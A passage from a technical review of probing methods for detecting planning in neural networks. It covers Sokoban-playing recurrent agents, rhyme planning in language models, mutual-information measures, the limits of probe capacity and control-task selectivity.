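The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers for the square in question and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five classes. A larger one reads the surrounding 3 × 3 block and has 1,440. Probes this small can hardly work out a route through a level by themselves, and the baseline probes on the raw board were a further check on this. Most squares in most positions have the label "never", so the comparison uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes with equal weight for rare and common ones.

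The probes on the network's activations did far better than the baselines at all three layers. The choice of layer mattered a good deal in Leela but made little difference here, though layer 2 was generally slightly better than layer 1. Widening the input to the 3 × 3 block barely helped the probes on the network but helped the raw-board baseline a lot. This is good evidence that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns, instead of spreading it over neighbouring squares.

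The results depended somewhat on when the network was probed. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it fifteen extra ticks of computation, the F1 scores rose from tick to tick. A probe applied only at the first tick would have found a poorer plan than one applied later to the same level.

They then tested whether the network uses the information the probes decode. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations of the long route's first square. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each kind that the agent then solved by the long route.

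| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though for the agent's route their success varied between sets, with standard deviations above 30 points. Edits to the box's route became more effective from the first layer to the third, even though the probes read the plan about equally well at each. Probe accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how effective an edit there will be.

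### Other ways to cut up the plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and defined a plan by time, as the sequence of the agent's future actions. To extract the plan, however, they used labels for squares, much like those of Bush and colleagues, and a hypothetical future board to work out where the agent would be. Their push-direction probe identified at least 90% of the box moves fifty steps before they happened.

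A linear probe that tried to read the action at a fixed future step directly would probably do much worse, even on this network. The reason is that a plan stored as arrows on squares has to be followed to find out what happens at a given step. Suppose the agent's next move is right or down, and each of the two squares it could reach has its own arrow, also right or down. Let r be 1 if the next move is right and 0 if it is down. Let x and y be the arrows on the right-hand and lower squares, with 1 again meaning right. The move after next is then

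r × x + (1 − r) × y.

To be right whenever the two arrows differ, a linear probe with score ar + bx + cy + d must satisfy a + b + d > 0, b + d < 0, a + c + d < 0 and c + d > 0. The first two inequalities imply that a is positive and the last two that it is negative, so no linear probe gets every case right. The best one gets seven of the eight equally likely combinations. With a longer horizon, the agent could be on more squares and the formula would involve more products. A researcher who plotted accuracy against the number of steps might then see it decline steadily and conclude that the network plans only a few moves ahead, even though the network represented the arrows for the whole route.

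This is an inference about how the plan is stored, and the network could in principle also keep a list of actions by time. The agent's habit of walking in circles would make such a list awkward, because a detour changes what the agent does at step ten but not the pushes planned for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, and that its plan improves faster while it does so. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

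They also compared labels that describe squares with labels for the next box and the next target. The table gives each probe's F1 score on hard levels and the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without making the level obviously unsolvable.

| Label | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
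|---|---|---|---|
| Push direction of a box, by square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent, by square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Probes for the next box scored slightly higher than probes for the agent's direction, but edits based on either had little effect. Only the probe for the push direction both scored well and produced effective edits. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the sequence of box moves contains most of what is needed to solve a level, which may be why the network relies on it.

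The 7.1% for the agent's direction looks inconsistent with the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues obtained with nearly the same label. Their levels probably explain the difference. They placed all the boxes in a separate region, so the agent only had to walk there, and they edited several squares of its route. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels and edited one square at a time. Someone who ran only Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment could have concluded that the network did not use a plan of its own path.

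An attempt to automate this kind of research also suggests that the choice of label matters. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave several systems of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their findings. They divided those findings into eleven parts and counted how many each system recovered. Station, their own system, recovered 75.8% on average, while the other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. From the records, they judged that the weaker systems had chosen unsuitable probing targets early on, which hampered their later work on planning and interventions.

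This is only suggestive. Du and Chung inferred the cause from the records and did not test it by giving the weaker systems better targets. Chung is also a co-author of Bush's. The original findings appeared before the language models behind the agents were released, so some agents may have remembered them from training. But even Station's agents, which generally found probing targets like the original ones, missed the finding that the network plans from both ends at once.

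### Reading the plan from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network from their 2024 study and found that it stores its plan in a form simple enough to read without a probe. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square, and a channel consists of the values of one of those numbers across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, most of which are active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right.

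Labelling channels by eye is subjective, so the labels were tested by removing channels' memory of previous steps while leaving them able to respond to the current board. Removing this memory from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but removing it from a random 37 path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

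The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. Its layers are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small table of weights, a kernel, at every square. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels copy activity from a square to the next one along the route. For a corridor running left to right, a much simplified version of the rule for the "box right" channel is

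r_new(x) = r(x) + w × r(x − 1) + w × r(x + 1) + s(x),

where r(x) is the channel's value on square x, w is a positive weight and s(x) is a contribution from the board itself. The term with x − 1 extends the route forwards from the box, and the term with x + 1 extends it backwards from the target.

Suppose the box is on square 1 and the target is on square 7, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. The board's contribution first activates the channel on squares 1 and 6. One application of the rule adds squares 2 and 5, and the next adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. The contribution s(x) is negative at the target and at walls, which stops the activity from spreading past them. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it through the same kernels and erase it, which leaves room for another route.

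Other kernels carry activity from one direction's channels to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so the network turns mainly when it cannot go straight. When two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the strongest remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by cutting the connections between two of the directions in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

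This account explains why probes on single squares worked, but such probes could still mislead. The network has separate short-term and long-term channels because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over. Bush and colleagues' push-direction label records only the next push off each square, so a probe trained on it has no class for the later push. If the probe picked up the long-term channel, its prediction would count as an error.

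One group of the network's channels represents the next action on the agent's own square, and another copies it to every square so that the output layer can use it. The representations of later moves stay on the squares where those moves will happen. A linear probe on the agent's square would therefore find the next action easily but most likely find very little about the moves after it.

Probes also identified the important parts of the network imprecisely. Editing the path channels for the agent's movement changed its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probes. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The path-channel figure is lower for the agent's movement than for boxes because the agent's channels affect its action only when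 it is not pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not restrict the test to such moments. This is another reason to expect Bush and colleagues' edits to work better, since their agent had no boxes to push on the way.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also reported a null result that now looks different. They trained a probe to predict the value of each plan, meaning how good the network expected the plan to be, but found no representation of it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value, though they allowed that it might search with a different heuristic.

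In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels behave somewhat like a value. Targets add positive activity to a route, obstacles add negative activity, and the network picks the stronger route. But a route's strength does not follow the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step. The network prefers shorter routes because they link up sooner, not because their activity is stronger. A probe trained to predict reward from these channels could therefore fail even though the network compares routes.

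## How far ahead to probe in language models

Bush and colleagues avoided choosing a horizon in Sokoban by labelling each square with what would happen there next, whenever that was. Text has no board to attach the future to, so researchers who study language models have usually counted tokens. A fixed-offset probe takes the activation h at position i and predicts the token at position i + k:

p = softmax(Wₖh + bₖ).

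A linear probe for future tokens has a separate set of weights for each offset k, where k = 1 means the next token. Its classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a probe on Qwen3-32B, with activations of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, has about 778 million weights per offset. Accuracy falls towards the baseline as k increases, but the point where it reaches the baseline is not necessarily the limit of how far ahead the model represents future tokens.

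### From four tokens ahead to eight

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, to predict tokens 1 to 4 positions ahead, which the paper numbers 0 to 3. Some probes predicted the token directly. Others predicted the model's last-layer activation at the later position, which the model's output layer then turned into a token. The two kinds did about equally well.

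Pal and colleagues then tried a stronger decoder. They copied the activation into a second run of GPT-J, whose input was ten placeholder vectors instead of text, and trained those vectors so that the model would continue as it had in the original run. For tokens beyond the next one, this method matched GPT-J's output more than 48% of the time at the best layers, which were in the middle of the network. On average it scored 24.8% higher than the best of the other methods. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. Pal and colleagues suggest that the activation may contain information about how to finish a long word that a linear decoder can't recover.

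That comparison favours the stronger decoder, because it received more than the activation. To predict the third word of "New York City", it also got "New" and "York", while the linear probe had only the single activation before "New". The test tokens were also easier than average, since Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Accuracy at k = 2 ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. Much of what they recovered was therefore probably the rest of a name or a stock phrase. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) examined the separate question of whether a model stores such information for later use or has it as a by-product of predicting the next token.

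Ma and Rui extended the sweep to more distant tokens. They had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue 1,200 passages of general text, used 1,000 of them to train linear probes at every layer, and counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance and reached the token-frequency baseline at eight tokens ahead, which is their null result. Each accuracy figure is based on about 21,000 test tokens and has a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

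Ma and Rui ran this as a negative control, to check that their probes would not detect "plans" everywhere, before looking at text where planning ahead would help a model. They did not present it as evidence that the models don't plan.

### Two rhyming lines of different lengths

Suppose a model plans the rhyme of a couplet at the end of the first line. It has just written a line that ends in "night", and it stores the last word of the next line on the newline token. Here are two second lines it might write, counting each word as one token:

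- "and hid the moon from sight"
- "while every lantern in the harbour gave its light"

The rhyme word is six tokens after the newline in the shorter line and nine in the longer one. The table gives the label a probe on the newline would have to predict.

| Second line | k = 6 | k = 9 | Label "last word of the line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| and hid … sight | sight | a word from the line after | sight |
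| while every … light | harbour | light | light |

No single value of k makes the planned word the label for both lines. With k = 6, "sight" is the correct output for the first line, but the planned word is the wrong output for the second. The probe could avoid this error only if the activation also encoded the length of the coming line and the probe combined that length with the word. The label in the last column works for both lines, but a researcher has to know about rhyme to think of it.

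The sweep also reads the wrong activations. At k = 6, the label "light" is paired with the activation on "lantern", three tokens into the longer line. The model doesn't need to store the plan there, because its attention heads can retrieve it from the newline later. A probe trained on all positions together gets nearly all its examples from tokens like "lantern".

Scoring a fixed-offset probe over all positions can hide a plan. As a rough example, suppose one token in twenty is a line ending where the model perfectly stores the final word of the next line, and lines are equally likely to have any length from five to twelve tokens. If the probe predicts the token eight positions ahead (k = 8), the planned word is the right label at one line ending in eight. Reading the plan perfectly would then raise accuracy over all positions by at most 0.6 percentage points (1/20 × 1/8). That is about the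 size of Ma and Rui's margin of error, and general text contains far fewer couplets than this example assumes. Their curve could therefore look the same even if all three models planned every rhyme they wrote.

### Probes at the end of the line

For their main experiment, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 rhyming couplets, removed the second lines, and had the models they were studying write new ones. The label was the last word of the model's second line, however far away it was. On average, that word came eight tokens after the newline, the same distance at which the probes on general text had given null results.

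Linear probes on the last word of the first line and on the newline predicted the rhyme word far better than probes on the tokens of the second line. Someone using a fixed-offset sweep would expect the opposite, because the second line's tokens are closer to the rhyme. The newline's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. It was indistinguishable from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8 billion parameters.

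Even the large advantage may not be evidence of a plan. If the newline attends to the last word of the first line, its activation will contain "night", and a probe can learn that lines after "night" tend to end in "light". To test for this, Ma and Rui used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had in chess. They took a prompt whose first line ended in a word such as "fright", replaced the activation on one token with the one from a copy whose first line ended in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear".

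Ma and Rui found that in the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, swapping the activation on the first line's last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working and swapping the newline began to work, reaching 63% at layer 33, as the information moved from the word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, swapping the last word worked, but swapping the newline had almost no effect at any layer. Swapping the newline at all layers at once redirected 67% of the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any of the other thirteen models. Those models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they need it, so a successful probe on their newline reads information that the model doesn't use there.

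The experiments also produced a null result that depended on how many attention heads were swapped at once. Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme to the newline through heads in layers 28 and 30. Swapping the output of any one head had no measurable effect, and neither did swapping the three that attended most strongly to the last word, but swapping five together redirected 46% of the rhymes.

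The position to probe also varies between models. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and newline at the end of a line as one token, while Gemma-3 uses two. Probing the token before the newline would therefore read the rhyming word in Llama but the comma in Gemma. Swapping the comma had almost no effect. *What's the plan* (2026) reports a similar difference between two models of about the same size. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on the last word of the first line and on the newline. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was active on the words but not on the newline. In each model, adding a vector to the activations could change the rhyme only at the tokens where the feature was active.

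### Tracing backwards from the rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model plans came from a method that needs no probe and no choice of k. *Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They had trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces part of the model's computation with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any time. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which starts from one output and traces which features raised its probability, which features raised those, and so on back to the prompt.

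The graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the newline before the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "habit". Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when Lindsey and colleagues did it at the newline. In a test on 25 random poems, adding a feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

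"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for the planned word in only about half the poems. It suggests that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

Jacopin tested how far the result extends to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. With prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, steering towards another word worked at or next to the final token in every case and never at a newline. A search through all the features active on the newline found no more that pointed to the coming rhyme than at other positions in the line. When the models wrote the whole last line, the word Jacopin injected at the newline became the line's first word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later did not change.

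The earlier tests relied on transcoder features that Jacopin had found by searching for those that directly promote a rhyming word, so they would have missed a plan stored through other features. Jacopin's last test avoided this problem by replacing the entire activation on the newline, at every layer, with that of a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, and the experiment could have detected an effect of 1.4%. This is good evidence that these four models don't keep the rhyme on the newline. Jacopin does not treat it as a refutation of the result for Claude, which is a much larger model. Ma and Rui's results suggest the same caution, since they could not redirect rhymes from the newline in any Gemma-3 model below 27 billion parameters.

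*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a third arrangement when it traced circuits through couplets in the Qwen3 models. The larger models began the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend to the first line, which brought over features such as "rhymes with -ayed". A probe for the rhyme that read only the first half of the second line could fail on these models, and its null result would correctly indicate that they had not yet chosen the word.

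### Testing every later token

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, object that earlier studies fixed the planning horizon in advance. Their own definition covers any distance. It uses features from sparse autoencoders, and a feature at some token counts as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output table ranks the later word among the top few tokens that the feature promotes.
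- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the direction from the activation changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

A feature that meets the first criterion but influences the word only immediately before the model writes it counts as improvisation. Testing every feature at every token would be slow, because Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of 16,000 features, and a 100-token prompt would require about 42 million tests (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be missing a zero). Nainani and colleagues therefore kept only the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and token that mattered most for the next token.

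Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet, and it completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria for planning at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

On short programming tasks, the same model did sometimes plan by these criteria, at very different distances. In one task, a feature active eleven tokens beforehand promoted the "1" in code that sorts pairs by their second element. In another, a feature on the word "find" in the task description promoted a "2" more than 160 tokens later, in the formula for the tetrahedral numbers. An eight-token sweep would have missed both. The second example is doubtful because the feature was in the model's first layer, and suppressing it may have disrupted how the model processed the task description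 without affecting any plan.

The criteria can also miss plans. The first tests for a particular word, but a model might settle on a rhyming sound before it settles on a word, and the circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et". The second requires the plan to affect the words in between, so a model that chose "habit" early but would have written the same words before it anyway would count as improvising. Nainani and colleagues say they do not claim the definitions are complete.

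### Mutual information in place of probe scores

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, gave up on probes for this purpose. They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to continue strings from an invented grammar. In the other, the prompt listed a network's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six nodes from node 1 to node 2.

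The probed model had about 0.3 billion parameters and was trained on the grammar. A separate two-layer probe predicted each later token in a string from the model's activations at every layer and position of the string's opening. Only the probe for the very next token did clearly better than chance, and its success was close to guaranteed because its input included the last-layer activation from which the model computes its own next-token prediction. Probes that predicted the model's later activations also showed no clear trend with distance.

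Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a linear probe is a special case of their two-layer probe, so their results set an upper bound on what a linear probe could extract. This holds for the best possible probe of each kind if the hidden layer is wide enough. Since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, 64 hidden units can reproduce the 32 scores of any linear probe for a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It may not hold for trained probes. The input had up to about 590,000 numbers (24 layers × 24 positions × 1,024 numbers per activation), so a flexible probe could overfit and do worse than a linear one, particularly a linear probe that read only one well-chosen activation. The bound also doesn't limit what the activations contain, because both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer fail on onion codes.

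Their alternative measure first compresses activations into codes. One network assigned a single code, out of 256, to the prompt's activations from all layers but the last. Another assigned one of 64 codes to the last-layer activation at each later token. Neither network used labels. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together to estimate the mutual information between the model's early computation and its later decisions.

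On the grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens further on, but it did not fall in the same way on the path-finding task. For paths of four nodes, the early computation shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. The early computation also held more information about a correct path that the model did not write than about a decoy that never reached the goal. For models trained in the usual way, the ratio between these two amounts was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. Labels taken from the model's output would leave out the unwritten path.

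Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran the probes only on the grammar, where their own measure also finds a short horizon, so they can't say whether probes would have missed the longer horizon in path-finding. The grammar also expands most symbols by choosing at random among three to five options, so if the model sampled its continuations, the best achievable score for a distant token was low.

As with probes, a low value may not mean that the information is missing from the activations. The codes are computed from the activations, so they cannot share more information than the activations do, and the compression may have lost some of it. A high value doesn't prove planning either, because a prompt that determines the answer will be informative about later decisions however the model reaches them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons within one task.

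One criticism of probes applies to Ma and Rui's results. A probe for a variable that never changes gets a perfect score, even though a constant shares no information with anything, so raw scores for different variables are not comparable. Ma and Rui report that their probe for the rhyme word did far better than their eight-token probe on general text. Some of that gap may exist because the closing words of couplets are easier to guess than tokens in general. Their comparison between positions in the same couplets is safer, since the labels are the same at each position.

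### Paragraphs and outlines

A model may also plan what to say without planning which words to use. If it plans a paragraph about a roof, the token eight places ahead could be "tiles", "the" or "slate", and a fixed-offset probe will usually be wrong. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, therefore tried to decode the content of a whole paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line before it.

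They did this in two ways. First, they copied the activations on the blank line into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to the vector that a separate text-compression model would assign to the coming paragraph, then turned that vector back into text. They scored how similar the results were to the real paragraph, and compared these scores with those for text the model wrote after seeing only the paragraph's first few tokens.

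The linear map scored 0.55 and the copied activations 0.43. An empty prompt scored 0.20, the first five tokens 0.50, and the full original context 0.82. The activations on the blank line were therefore about as informative as five tokens of the real text. The linear map placed the subject in at least a related field 76% of the time, against 43% for the copied activations. The order was reversed for details with some supporting facts, with 3% for the linear map and 15% for the copied activations. For details, the same activations therefore give a near-null result or a modest success, depending on the decoder.

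The results also depended on token position. In Gemma-2-9B, text decoded from the tokens just before the blank line between paragraphs had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded from the blank line itself. Someone who probed only the last word of a paragraph would have concluded that the model did not represent what came next.

Pochinkov and colleagues then looked for an outline of the whole document in the activations at the end of the prompt, and found much less. The decoded outline matched the real subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but matched even minimal details only 24% of the time. The prompts named the topics, so the subject could have come from the prompt without any planning, which makes the weak result for details more informative. The researchers think it is more likely that such a small model does not plan at this scale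 than that it had a plan that a linear map could not read. But the experiments they cite as support were about single paragraphs, and they read the outline from only one position. They also acknowledge that plans may be spread over many tokens and that a negative result does not rule out plans their methods can't decode.

### One action ahead

Some probes in the planning literature have a much shorter horizon than the word "planning" suggests. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* trained Gemma-2-9B to write complete plans for two puzzles, stacking blocks and flying packages between cities. When the models wrote only the actions, they solved 97% to 100% of new problems of the sizes seen in training.

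To test what the models represented, the study stopped a plan at a random step, added each possible next action in turn, and averaged the activations over that action's tokens. Linear probes on these averages distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly from the middle layers up. Other probes predicted the state of the puzzle after the action, one statement at a time. They predicted perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly at predicting whether one given block lay on another.

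The poor result is a null for the state one action ahead, or for the present state if one counts from the end of the action. It does not show whether the model looks ahead to the goal. It is also doubtful evidence that the models lose track of the blocks, since they would then struggle to solve so many problems. The study suggests that imbalanced labels may explain some of the difference, because a given pair of blocks is rarely stacked. The choice of tokens to probe could matter too. A model might store each block's position on the tokens where the prompt or an earlier action mentioned that block, as Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme on the newline, and an average over the latest action would miss most of that information.

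The nulls for language models therefore cover quite different ground:

| Study | Model | What the test looked for, and where | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-70B | The exact token, from one activation anywhere in general text | 8 tokens | Level with token frequencies |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3 and Llama-3 up to 8 billion parameters | The rhyme word, from the newline and from the next token | The rest of the line, about 8 tokens | No clear advantage for the newline |
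| Jacopin | Four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | A change of rhyme after swapping the newline's activations | One line | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the swap |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features that promote a later word and shape the words before it, in one couplet | Any distance within the line | None |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | A 0.3-billion-parameter model of a grammar | The exact token, from all activations of the opening | 2 tokens or more | No clear gain over chance |
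| Pochinkov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | An outline, from the end of the prompt | The whole document | Subject often right, details mostly wrong |
| *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* | Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | Which block is on which, from the tokens of the latest action | One action at most | Poor F1 scores |

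## Probes strong enough to compute the answer themselves

A researcher whose linear probe fails can try a more powerful one, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. But a powerful enough probe will appear to find lookahead even in a network that does none. Suppose someone trains a network only to list the legal moves in a chess position. The network has no use for lookahead, but a linear probe can read the position from its activations. A researcher could then build a probe that reads the position and runs a chess engine on it to find the best line. This probe will predict the best move two turns ahead almost perfectly, although all the searching happens inside the probe.

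Nanda gives a similar extreme case for Othello, where the "probe" is a large model that extracts the list of moves and works out the board from them. A probe with hidden layers can learn a small part of such a computation during training without the researcher intending it, and its score doesn't show which part the probe computed.

### Why an unlimited probe always succeeds

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this worry into a theorem. Let s be the network's input, h its activations and V the variable the probe predicts. Suppose that no two inputs produce the same activations, so that someone could in principle work back from h to s. Then

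I(V; s) ≥ I(V; h) ≥ I(V; s).

The left inequality holds because the network computes h from s, and processing can't add information about V. The right inequality holds because s is a function of h. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about V as the input does.

The assumption about distinct activations is mild. Pimentel and colleagues defend it by noting that there are only countably many sentences, so two of them would almost never land on exactly the same vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights. (Both arguments ignore rounding.)

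In chess, the position also determines the best line, so I(V; s) = H(V). Therefore H(V | h) = 0, and a probe with unlimited capacity and data predicts the line perfectly at every layer, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe for grammar would provide insights about language but not about the network. By the same reasoning, a perfect probe for future moves would teach us about chess but not about the network.

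The theorem has limits. A recurrent network with a small state may lose part of its input, and when a language model picks its words partly at random, the prompt doesn't determine them. Real probes also have limited power, as Pimentel and colleagues found in their own experiments. They estimated how much information about a word's part of speech a probe could extract from BERT, a language model whose activation for a word depends on the whole sentence, and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations must contain at least as much of this information as fastText's vectors, because they determine the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes with different settings and kept the best. The estimate for BERT was still lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish.

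These six results must be wrong, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the errors to finite training data. Information theory assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities and so learns nothing from more examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this among the properties that clash with intuitions about machine learning. A probe has to learn the probabilities from examples, so even a powerful one can produce a null result that a theorem rules out.

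### Usable information

If the information is always there, a probe's score can only measure how easy it is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a definition. Let Q be a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The information about V that Q can use from h is

I_Q(h → V) = H_Q(V) − H_Q(V | h),

where H_Q(V | h) is the lowest average log loss that any probe in Q can reach from h, and H_Q(V) is the lowest that a probe can reach while ignoring h. If Q contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information.

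The robot turns left when two numbers in its activation share a sign. A linear probe predicts the turn no better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. A probe with four hidden units can bring its loss on the same activation arbitrarily close to zero by using larger weights, so the usable information for that family of probes is one bit.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information. In the same way, a chess network can turn a board from which no linear probe can read the winning move into an activation from which one can.

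The subtraction also removes the distortion that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found in raw probe scores, because the usable information about a variable that never changes is zero.

The definition doesn't tell a researcher which family of probes to choose, and a null result holds only for the chosen family. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) adopts usable information because it "is not vacuous for deterministic networks", and defines what a model knows as what a linear probe can predict. In one experiment, the model answered "yes" to all 1,703 test items, but a linear probe still separated valid items from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under this definition, then, a model can know things that its answers don't show. But where linear probes score low at every layer, the paper calls the result "Absence" and concludes that internal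 access has nothing to recover. That conclusion holds for linear access and might be false for other kinds.

### Control labels

Researchers have developed several tests for whether a probe computes the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task whose labels no network could have learned. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

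| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably help. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

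Control labels can also overturn a null. A probe with one hidden layer predicted parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. By this standard comparison, ELMo's second layer showed no sign of having learned anything about parts of speech. But the probe's accuracy on random control tags was about 88% from ELMo's second layer, compared with 95.5% from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising words, while the probe on ELMo relied more on what training had added.

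Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so selectivity only rewards probes for memorising badly. People also memorise much of their language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem when it tested a probe built from prompts to a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

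### Description length

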